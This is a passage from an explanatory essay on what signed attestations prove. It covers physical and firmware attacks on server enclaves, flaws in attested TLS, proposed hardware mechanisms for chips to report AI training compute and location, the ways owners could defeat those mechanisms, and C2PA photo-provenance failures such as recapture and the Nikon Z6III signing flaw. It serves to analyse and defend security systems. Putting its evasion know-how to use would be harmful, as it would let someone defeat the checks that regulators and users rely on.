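Chuang and colleagues object to how people use the guarantee. Intel and AMD design server enclaves for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, but many applications use enclaves explicitly to avoid having to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server anywhere, provided that it presents a valid attestation. The operator of such a server has physical access to it and is the person the enclave is supposed to protect against. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, handles millions of dollars each month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead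 of its users without detection.

Ordinary cloud customers have a milder version of the same problem. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that people buy confidential computing to protect data even from the cloud provider. They say someone might get the brief physical access that DDRop needs through technicians or contractors who can reach the racks, tampering during delivery, or authorities who compel access.

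The premise has also become harder to accept as the price of these attacks has fallen. Asad and colleagues still correctly describe them as needing specialised equipment, but the parts cost $159, so the cost no longer keeps many people out. An attacker still needs physical access to the machine, which a stranger running it in their basement already has. Access is much harder to get at a large provider such as Google, whose data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, according to the Ritual engineer's review.

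Intel and AMD are right about what they promised, but many users needed something else, as Chuang and colleagues point out. Both makers openly exclude active tampering. Users could accept that exclusion if they could check whether it was harmless in their case. Rezabek and colleagues identify the real gap as the attestation report's lack of evidence that the machine is in a place where nobody can tamper with it.

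Some people who work with enclaves would claim less for them. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology lacks security certifications but can make attacks by the host more complex and adds significant defence in depth. The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's firmware attestation, as saying that removing the host from the list of trusted parties is a bad idea. She sees the purpose of enclaves as making it too expensive for anyone to force a provider to hand over customer data, which they can do without being unbreakable.

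### Failures that fall within the threat model

An attacker can also break into a secure enclave without physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026), from a group at ETH Zurich, presents what the researchers call a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attacker must control the hypervisor and the server's BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) and needs an attached device such as a graphics card. A cloud operator can have all of these without touching the memory modules. AMD's threat model explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted, so the attack falls within it.

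The protection failed because part of the table that records who owns each page of memory remained uninitialised, even though start-up finished without errors. This let the researchers read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine in all 1,000 attempts. They also obtained reports for a malicious virtual machine that described a harmless one. They tested one AMD Zen 5 processor and think the two previous generations may also be affected.

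Here the machine does not meet S, and AMD treats this as a bug. It lists a firmware fix dated August 2026 and planned to give server makers a further update in December. The table had already failed before this. RMPocalypse corrupted it in 2025, and in *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) also misled the separate processor during start-up and forged reports. Mior is a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked did not remove. Customers who accept the premise about physical access must also accept the premise that the firmware is flawless, which has a poor record.

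Skyfall shows that a vendor may repair a type of weakness that it has excluded from its threat model. *SKYFALL*, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week as Mior, describes how privileged software can recover data that a protected virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key, though from a test machine that they had modified to make the key easier to capture. Such leaks are side channels, which Asad and colleagues list as outside the threat model along with physical attacks. AMD nevertheless assigned a CVE and issued new microcode. It probably treated Skyfall differently from the interposer attacks because an update could help against Skyfall, whereas the interposers exploit the design of the encryption engine.

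The connection between the user and the enclave is a separate problem. After checking an attestation, a user still has to send data over the internet to the machine that produced it. Attested TLS is meant to ensure that the data reaches that machine, by combining attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues formally analysed attested TLS and found two ways it can fail.

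In a diversion attack, two enclaves on different machines run identical software, and an attacker redirects the user's connection to the wrong one. That enclave's attestation is valid because it runs the software the user expected. In a relay attack, the user verifies a legitimate server but encrypts data to a malicious machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection and that none prevented relay attacks. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

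Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the fault lies in one way of attaching an attestation to a connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna and says that the company's architecture already avoids the problem, so he has an interest in the answer. But he seems right that this is a protocol fault, which engineers can correct without replacing chips. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the subject. According to Sardar (2026), it is the organisation's first group whose charter includes formal analysis.

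Sakurai thinks the relay problem is less serious than it looks. If the protocol ties the attestation to the server's own certificate, a relay needs a private key from inside the enclave. Sakurai argues that, ordinary software bugs aside, getting that key would take a physical attack. Likewise, a diversion harms the user only if the second machine is held by someone who can tamper with it. On this view, both problems depend on where the machine is.

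### Who vouches for the building?

Each server processor has a unique number that a user can obtain during attestation. Someone can therefore vouch for that particular processor, and several schemes do this, differing mainly in who vouches.

| Scheme | What the user checks | Whom the user trusts again |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | The processor's number is on the list | Whoever confirmed that those machines are in a secure place |
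| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner has signed a certificate for this processor | The owner |
| AMD's provider keys | The report carries a signature from a key that AMD issues to one cloud provider | The cloud provider |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A second security chip, certified by the provider, gives matching evidence | The data centre and the second chip |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A shared register links the processor to a location | The members who inspect machines and vote on entries |
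| TEE Anchor | An organisation has certified this processor | The organisation's guards and purchasing staff |

All of them still require trust in the processor's maker, but they stop an attacker from buying a server, breaking it at home and passing it off as a machine in a bank's data centre. Sakurai points out that a stolen attestation key is useless if it comes from a processor that nobody has certified, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that processor. The attacker therefore has to reach one of the approved machines.

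Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance, which requires evidence from both the enclave and a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records how a computer started. They prove, in a formal model, that the combination ties a virtual machine to its location even when all the host's software is hostile. The proof does not cover the people guarding the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, arguing that it would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own hardware.

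That is plausible for a large provider with many customers, but much less so for a small one with a single valuable tenant. It also doesn't cover a provider that is forced to act. According to the Ritual engineer's review, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. If a government compelled a provider to tamper with a server, the ownership certificate would still be valid.

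TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own proposal, is simpler. Any organisation, such as a cloud company, a bank or a blockchain community, can certify its processors, and the check takes about five milliseconds. By Sakurai's account, evidence from a Trusted Platform Module takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and introduces weaknesses of its own. But Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, whether through mismanagement or supply-chain tampering. The threat model therefore still excludes a dishonest technician, the first example on De Meulemeester and colleagues' list.

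The Proof of Cloud Alliance spreads the responsibility among several organisations. Its members may witness a machine in person, and they add a new entry to the register only by majority vote. This makes it harder for any single member to lie, but the procedure is slow and costly.

What customers get depends on the provider. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that Google's reports for protected virtual machines contained no Google signature, so anyone could run Google's published firmware on a server at home and obtain a report that looked the same. Microsoft's cloud includes a statement that the machine is in its data centre, but the processor's measurement covers Microsoft's own software layer rather than the customer's system. Amazon's Nitro makes Amazon the only root of trust and does not encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's enclaves do.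 The review concluded that in all three cases "you trust the operator". It considered Intel's ownership endorsements the most promising remedy but said the tools were not yet available. Sakurai reports that Intel now ships them.

Nobody would need to vouch for the premise if server processors checked whether memory is intact and current. Chuang and colleagues say that doing this for large memories needs more research, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for such hardware. Manufacturers can build chips that resist physical attack when customers ask for them. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*), but these are a separate product line and don't protect servers already in use.

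For a hospital that rents from a large provider, vouching is probably good enough. The hospital has to trust the provider's physical security again, but it is still protected from other tenants and from administrators with only remote access, barring bugs like Mior. An open blockchain network loses more. The WireTap paper recommends that such networks stop accepting machines from arbitrary participants as trusted, which means giving up the openness that enclaves were supposed to make safe.

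How much a network loses also depends on what it uses enclaves for. If several operators run the same computation, one honest operator is enough to reveal a false result, so adding operators helps. But each additional operator who holds a secret is another place it can leak from. Secret Network gave all its validating machines the same master key, and Chuang and colleagues obtained it by breaking into a single machine's enclave.

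## Could AI chips give trustworthy reports of what they compute?

An enclave protects its user from the machine's operator only if the operator does not tamper with the hardware. Under several proposals for governing AI, a government would rely on the same technology for signed reports from AI chips about what the chips' owners are doing with them. This use is more demanding because the owners might be rival states or companies avoiding a rule, and they would have the chips in their own buildings.

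### Why governments want chips to report

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why policy proposals focus on this processing power, or compute, rather than data or algorithms. Training sites draw so much electricity that outsiders can detect them, export controls can keep chips from particular buyers, and anyone with access can count the computation, usually in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers who use more than 10²⁵ of these operations to train a general-purpose model. But regulators get these figures from the developers, and Ansari found no independent technical check on them in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

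US export controls have a similar gap. They restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a policy researcher told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*) that the agency that writes them, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cannot reliably tell where a chip goes after its first export. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Investigating such cases takes staff, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. Honest owners might also welcome better evidence because, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out, a chip that could prove its location would let its owner show that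 it had not gone to a forbidden buyer.

Other proposals aim to do much more than stop chip smuggling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues for a worldwide "pause button" that would stop anyone from using more than an agreed amount of compute to train a model. It argues for this over testing finished models because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

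The requirement (R in the notation of the zoo turnstile example) is that nobody trains a model above the limit without permission. The specification (S) is that each chip counts its work, signs the count and stops when it should. The proposals differ mainly in what they assume about the world (W).

### Records of training

Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that firmware on each chip should save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. As Ansari describes the scheme, the chip reduces each snapshot to a hash, a short number that works like an enclave's measurement, and stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. Inspectors later read the logs of a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's account of the training run. Shavit built on an earlier method in which a checker repeats short stretches of the training to see whether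 one snapshot leads to the next. Since the developer will not want to hand over its model, both sides would agree on a neutral computer cluster for these checks.

The hash is evidence that the developer has not swapped the snapshot since the chip recorded it, but the scheme assumes that the firmware recorded all the training. The replay test is also unfinished, because Shavit left provably secure and efficient protocols for future work.

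Sampling makes the scheme affordable. Suppose a forbidden run used 1 per cent of all registered chips. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, the probability that they find at least one of those involved is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip, so the same arithmetic that worked against the film studios helps them, provided that the register is complete and the logs are genuine.

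### A second processor in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would give each AI chip a device to monitor it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) stipulates that nobody should be able to bypass the device's checks, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the hardware, and that decision-makers should be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware. In the design Ansari summarises, a "guarantee processor" shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitors every instruction and all data going in or out.

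According to the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), such a processor could check that a developer had not used certain training data, make safety tests compulsory in large training runs, or let a model's weights leave only in encrypted form. The cryptography would protect the processor's records from later alteration. All of this depends on the enclosure staying closed and all the relevant traffic passing through the processor. Claims about what a chip has *not* done depend especially on the second condition, because they require an account of everything it did in the period. Claims about data have a further weakness, because a hash identifies a particular file but does not establish what the file contains.

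The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they concede, in a passage Ansari quotes, that early versions "may need to compromise on security" and that a high standard of physical protection could take several years. They no longer expect chips to enforce rules entirely automatically, partly because governments would see that as violating their sovereignty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers both international agreements in which chips only help with verification and agreements that build rules into the chips.

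### Licences and caps

A signed licence would make a chip work much like a prepaid electricity meter. The regulator signs a message that allows the chip a set amount of computation before a set date, and the chip can check the signature offline. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down. Ansari reports that in a version described by the research institute RAND, it slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Another design, by James Petrie, spreads about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each controlling logic that the chip needs to work. These circuits would add less than 1 per cent to the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

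The signature shows that the regulator issued the licence, as long as nobody has copied the regulator's signing key. The scheme also relies on the chip counting its work correctly and on the owner being unable to make it skip the check. A simple version might be added to existing chips through a firmware update, but an update cannot add protection against physical attack.

A cap on computation, which halts the chip at a fixed total, is cruder. The H100 already has counters that could track the total, but engineers built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner because firmware can access them. Signing the count would show that nobody changed it after it was signed, but not that the counter had recorded all the work.

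Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe a "fixed set" mechanism, in which fast connections would work only within an approved group of chips, so that nobody could join many small groups into a large cluster. This assumes that training a large model needs fast connections. According to research that Ansari cites, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds, although it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the leading models.

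### Timing the answer

Location checks have the firmest basis in physics. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the exchange takes time t and c is the speed of light, the distance d between them satisfies

d ≤ ct / 2

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Network congestion can only delay the answer, so it can make the chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer. Using several servers can narrow down where the chip is.

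*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that verifying a chip's location in software would be feasible and fairly cheap. The method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and IAPS considers it precise enough for export controls. Ansari reports an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years, with several dozen servers.

A quick answer shows that something holding the chip's key is nearby. This means the chip itself is nearby only if the key has never left it, and the interposer studies of server processors showed that an owner can sometimes extract such a key. We learn very little from a slow answer, because the chip may be abroad or the network may be busy.

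Even with a chip's correct location, a regulator may lack information it needs, such as who is using the chip and for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### What a true report leaves out

Even if the hardware is intact and every report is accurate, a regulator knows how much the chip computed and perhaps with which program, but not whether the result was harmful. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) separates these two questions in its design for a system that releases computing time to an AI agent when enough of the people it affects support it. One part of the system attests facts, such as which model ran and how much compute it used. Another part judges whether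 there was harm, and people can challenge its findings. The paper excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm from the scheme and leaves it to a fixed safety ceiling.

The amount of computation is a poor guide to harm in some of the cases that matter most. Ansari notes that adapting a finished model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safeguards. Training on that scale would fall below any plausible cap on compute. Developers can also use a large model to train a smaller one that stays below the cap, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

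Owners can also divide the work. Ansari cites a RAND calculation about BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, the same training could appear as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Every chip's report would be true, but a regulator would notice the total only by combining reports from several cloud companies and recognising that the jobs belonged together.

The scheme would get no reports from smuggled chips whose new owners have disabled the reporting, older chips without the mechanism, or chips from manufacturers that never joined. Ansari quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop reporting hardware and another four years for it to spread widely enough. In 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors, so governments could have imposed a design on nearly all of them through three companies. China is investing heavily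 to end its dependence on these companies, so the scheme's assumption of complete coverage may become less accurate while engineers are still developing the hardware.

### Companies, criminals and states

Ansari divides possible attackers into three tiers, because protection that stops a company may not stop a state:

1. Commercial firms want to avoid costs or reporting duties. Ansari expects them mostly to interfere with software, which signed firmware and a secure start-up process can in principle prevent.
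2. Well-resourced groups outside government can attack selected chips physically with equipment that is on the open market.
3. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and edit its circuits. They would have to repeat this for each chip, so Ansari worries more about a backdoor that somebody inserts during design or manufacture and that every chip in the production run then contains.

Ansari relies on RAND's report on hardware-enabled governance when discussing physical attack. RAND found that the H100's security features were meant for clouds in which several customers share a machine and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The best-developed hardware for these proposals therefore lacks the protection they need most. RAND called for more research into keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary has the hardware.

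The boundary between the lower two tiers now looks too optimistic, because almost any company could afford the equipment used in the interposer studies. Those studies attacked server processors rather than AI chips, but a report about an AI chip can depend on the processor beside it.

Ansari's point about repetition is stronger. One compromised chip, unlike one copied film, is little use to someone who needs thousands. If every chip has its own key, the attacker must repeat the physical work for each one. How much this deters attackers depends on the price of the chips. AI Frontiers mentions a deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia, or roughly $37,000 a chip. At that price, a smuggler could spend several thousand dollars defeating each chip's protection and still make a profit. A firmware flaw or a factory-installed backdoor would also work on every chip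 at once.

Ansari also rated 20 mechanisms for readiness. Several appear more than once because a simple version is closer to use than a robust one.

| Verdict | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' billing records; recognising AI training by its pattern of use, if customers cooperate; rough power monitoring; analysis of customs data; physical inspection; denying customers access to a cloud; export controls; reporting of training above a threshold; monitoring chip factories and restricting their equipment |
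| Near-term engineering | Recognising training that somebody has disguised; power monitoring that can identify AI; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks in software; chip registers; licence checks that use existing commercial enclaves; limits on cluster size from outside the chip; broad controls on chip production |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip; enclave attestation of training; Shavit's training records; FlexHEG; licence checks that resist a state; tamper-resistant location checks; off-switches in the chip; remote disabling; hardware that enforces licences |
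| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed; network limits built into chips; remote disabling that other states would accept |

These ratings are Ansari's own judgments of published work, made without a panel of experts, and secret projects may be further along. Still, nearly everything in the top row works without any special report from the chip, and most of what an international treaty would need is in the third row. Ansari advises governments to fund the research before they pass laws that depend on its success.

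### Sealed enclosures and false alarms

Tamper response is the usual defense against an owner who has the tools to break into a device. The device erases its keys when a sensor detects a sign of intrusion, such as a break in a fine wire mesh around the circuits. A FlexHEG device could also blow tiny internal fuses to disable the chip permanently.

Banks have long kept the keys that protect customers' PINs in sealed devices of this kind, called hardware security modules. The best-known published failure of these modules came from their software. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton extracted keys from an IBM module with a very high physical security rating by using commands that the module accepted, without opening the case. A perfect enclosure would not have helped. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would need software at least as complicated, because its rules have to be changeable.

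Banks also have an easier problem in two ways. A bank wants its module to stay secure and keeps it in its own guarded room, while the owner of an AI chip may be the person trying to break in. A bank's module also handles short messages, whereas a guarantee processor would have to inspect all of the enormous amount of data that an AI chip moves. Ansari found nothing published on how much this inspection would slow the chip down. Petrie's small security circuits avoid the bottleneck, but they are spread over the chip with no single barrier around them. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per circuit is enough, because the makers of smart cards and payment terminals have had to use space and power to prevent leaks.

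More sensitive sensors also produce more false alarms, for instance from a knock in transit or a failing battery. If an operator has 100,000 chips, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in a year, about 100 chips a year would erase their keys by mistake. If the alarm also blew the fuses, at $37,000 a chip, the operator would lose $3.7 million of hardware a year. A chip that has erased its keys by mistake also looks much like one that somebody has attacked, so a cheat could hope to pass off an attack as a false alarm. Operators would press for less sensitive sensors, which miss more real attacks.

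### Is probable detection enough?

Defenders of these schemes reply that a treaty does not need perfect hardware. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which looks for diverted nuclear material by combining declared inventories with inspections, remote surveillance and environmental samples. A treaty would then need to make it likely that anyone who trains a forbidden model is found out, rather than prevent all such training. A state could still attack its own chips, but the attack should leave traces. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, likewise suggests starting with chips that show lasting evidence of tampering. It thinks these chips could be secure enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and that later generations could be hardened to reduce the need for visits.

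Inspectors could also compare the chips' reports with other evidence, though all of it has premises of its own.

Inspectors can already check chips physically by counting them, comparing serial numbers and taking samples away for examination. This assumes that they know about the site, that the owner lets them in promptly, and that nothing important changes between visits. The most thorough form of inspection in the literature combines short-notice visits with destructive tests and continuous monitoring, but Ansari reports that even the people who proposed it do not yet consider it feasible.

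Electricity use is hard to hide, and infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres. Training BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. To convert such a figure into operations, inspectors must know which chips are running and how efficient they are. They also cannot tell AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation, by power readings alone, and Ansari found no study of how often such readings would raise a false alarm.

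Network traffic helps to distinguish the two. Software that combined it with measurements of power and chip activity recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested this method on customers who are trying to hide their activity. It works best when chips exchange data constantly, but the computers that trained a model called INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

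Fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, so a supply-chain register could list each chip at the factory, before it was sold. The register would be accurate only if the factories were honest and somebody recorded every later transfer. The smugglers in the $160 million case falsified their papers, and chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation that border guards could detect.

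Several imperfect checks can be strong together. If chip reports, power readings and the register each missed a violation 40 per cent of the time, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 6.4 per cent of the time. Independence is doubtful when the violator is a state, which may control the data centre, the power company and the customs service, but it is more reasonable to assume for a smuggling ring.

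The reply is therefore most persuasive for export controls, where late discovery still exposes the smugglers and helps stop the next shipment. It is less persuasive for a ban on training, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy and move. Inspectors who arrive after the run has ended may find evidence of the violation but can no longer undo it.

### Law and products in late 2026

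The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill, as drafted, allows chips to be tracked through facility inspections, company attestations, or signals from the chip. These methods give very different assurances. Relying on an attestation means trusting the company, which a structural guarantee is supposed to make unnecessary.

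The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Foster's account is consistent with IAPS's conclusion about software, but neither is evidence that the checks would survive a determined physical attack.

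The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that by 9 December 2026 the bill was part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill. Congress was then expected to pass the defence bill within days.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says the software estimates location from server data and communication delays. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. It said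 that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that its staff would continue to visit customers after delivery.

The requirement applies only to customers Nvidia knows about. Someone who buys smuggled chips has no reason to install the software, so the useful signal is a chip that should be reporting and has stopped. Someone then has to check in person, because the chip may have broken.

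*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's CSET, takes a similar view of location checks in general. It recommends a central system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads, and expects this to help enforcement and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. To avoid conflicts of interest, it recommends that a certified third party run the servers. Nvidia supplies both the chips and Fleet Intelligence, the software that tracks them, so a regulator who relies on the software is also relying on the company that sold the chips.

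## What does a signed sensor reading establish?

A chip that counts its own operations is reporting on something inside itself. A camera, a thermometer or a satellite-navigation receiver reports on something outside. Suppose a news desk receives a signed photograph of a flooded street. The editor would like to conclude three things:

1. These bits came from this device.
2. This device measured this physical signal, in this case the light that entered the lens.
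3. This event took place, so the street really flooded.

A valid signature supports only the first claim, and only if nobody has copied the key. The second also requires that the camera signs only what its own sensor has recorded, and that nothing has interfered with the sensor. The third also requires that the light came from a flooded street.

### What C2PA promises

The main standard for signed photographs comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Provenance means the history of a file. A camera that follows the standard attaches a manifest to each picture that lists assertions about such things as when and where it was taken, which software edited it and whether AI generated any of it. The manifest also contains a hash of the picture, and the camera signs the whole manifest. A validator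 program later checks the signature, recomputes the hash and checks that the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

C2PA's explainer warns that a file's history cannot by itself establish whether the content is "true, accurate or factual". *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that a legitimate signer can sign a misleading assertion.

But the explainer also describes a badge that tells users a picture is "authentic and intact", and its glossary defines authenticity as a set of facts that anyone can check for tampering. This is narrower than the word's usual meaning, as with "enter" in the zoo turnstile's specification. A reader who sees "authentic" beside the picture of the flooded street will probably think it means that the street flooded.

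Even the first claim is less secure than it should be. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the standard with formal methods in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* and concluded that versions 2.2 to 2.4 do not meet their own security goals. Validators do not have to check whether a manufacturer has revoked a key, so a forgery signed with a compromised key can pass. An attacker can also replace the trusted timestamp, because the signed data does not refer to it.

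The standard lets devices leave parts of a file unprotected so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS location unprotected. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one picture, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. Genuine pictures can also fail validation. One from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025, but the same file failed a year later.

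These faults are in the standard and the programs that implement it, so engineers can correct them. Version 2.3 and the Pixel already include some of the changes the researchers suggested. But even a perfect version would establish only the first claim.

Canon (2026) sells news organisations a system that adds timestamps from trusted authorities to pictures from C2PA cameras, so that editors can check the record when they publish. The timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time. This can refute an accusation that somebody forged the picture after that time, but it is not evidence of what was in front of the lens.

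### A television in front of the lens

In a recapture attack, somebody displays a fake picture on a screen and photographs it with a signing camera. The signature is valid and nobody has altered the file, so every cryptographic check passes. The second claim is also true, because the sensor accurately measured the light that reached it. But the light came from a screen, so the inference from the reading to the event is false. The fake enters the formal system as light, which is the reverse of the analog hole, where a protected film has to leave the system as light.

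In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell an original photograph from a photograph of a screen. They showed 43 adults at their university 16 photographs, half of them originals and half photographs of a high-quality television, and explained this at the start of the survey. On average the participants classified 50.15 per cent correctly, which is no better than guessing. Newspaper readers, who get no such warning, are unlikely to do better.

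Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* states that a digital signature alone cannot distinguish a real subject from a picture on a monitor. Sony's cameras therefore record depth information along with the image, and a paid service uses the depth information to check whether the subject was three-dimensional.

Liu and colleagues built a similar check for two phones. A sensor in the phone measures the distance to each part of the scene, while a machine-learning program estimates the scene's depth from the picture alone. If the phone is pointed at a street shown on a television, the program estimates a deep scene but the sensor measures a flat surface, and the system marks the mismatch for the viewer. In a test on 78 recaptures and 44 ordinary scenes, the system detected 94.81 per cent of the recaptures on an iPhone 14 Pro and 74.03 per cent on a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus.

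The Samsung version also raised false alarms on 17.78 per cent of ordinary scenes. The paper gives 0.02 per cent for the iPhone, but this is probably a fraction printed as a percentage, because one false alarm in 44 scenes would be more than 2 per cent. False alarms matter because most photographs are genuine. If 10 pictures in 1,000 were recaptures, the Samsung version would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 176 others, so about 24 out of 25 warnings would be false.

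According to Liu and colleagues, the check fails if the fake is a custom-shaped object with the right depth, such as a 3D-printed model. The phones' sensors reach only about 8 metres. The check can't help with flat subjects either, because a doctored contract on a screen is as flat as a real one on a desk. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use signed photographs as evidence in court.

Older recapture detectors look for faint patterns that a screen leaves in a picture taken of it. Liu and colleagues object that developers must train these detectors on the exact model of screen. *Chimera* reports fooling both recapture detectors and deepfake detectors with ordinary commercial cameras and screens.

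By December 2026 Sony was offering its service to photographers in general as well as to newsrooms. Sony says in a footnote that the service verifies how a photo was made, not whether claims about what it shows are true. Depth data can't distinguish a real flood from actors on a flooded film set, because both scenes are three-dimensional. The evidence also varies by model. Sony (2025) notes that the PXW-Z300, a camcorder that signs video, does not support depth detection.

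### The Nikon Z6III

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signatures to its Z6III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators who need "a high level of trustworthiness". About a week later, while the feature was still in beta, a user named Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture it should not have signed. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), the Z6III could combine images from several cameras, including one without C2PA enabled, and produce a result that passed the authenticity checks.

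Horshack then had the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) points out that the signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI picture, not a photograph of a screen.

For that reason, the Nikon case was a fault inside the camera rather than a failure at the boundary. A camera that photographs a television still meets any reasonable specification, whereas the Z6III signed a picture that had never reached its sensor as light. The first claim was still true, since the camera had signed the file, but the second was false. The attack didn't require breaking the cryptography. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that Horshack got around the check with the camera's own multiple-exposure function.

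Better hardware might not have prevented this. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), concludes that conventional offline cameras cannot provide high-confidence provenance and that manufacturers need to build secure enclaves into them. An enclave would protect the signing key from the camera's owner, who has physical access to the device. But the Z6III signed the pug image with its own key, so an enclave would have stopped Horshack only if it had also checked where the image came from.

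Nikon suspended the service and, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, decided to revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued. Revoking them was reasonable, although it withdrew Nikon's backing from genuine pictures as well as forgeries. It was only partly effective, because validators do not have to check for revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, they found that Adobe's validator still reported the signature on an AI image from Horshack's demonstration as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

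### Misleading a working sensor

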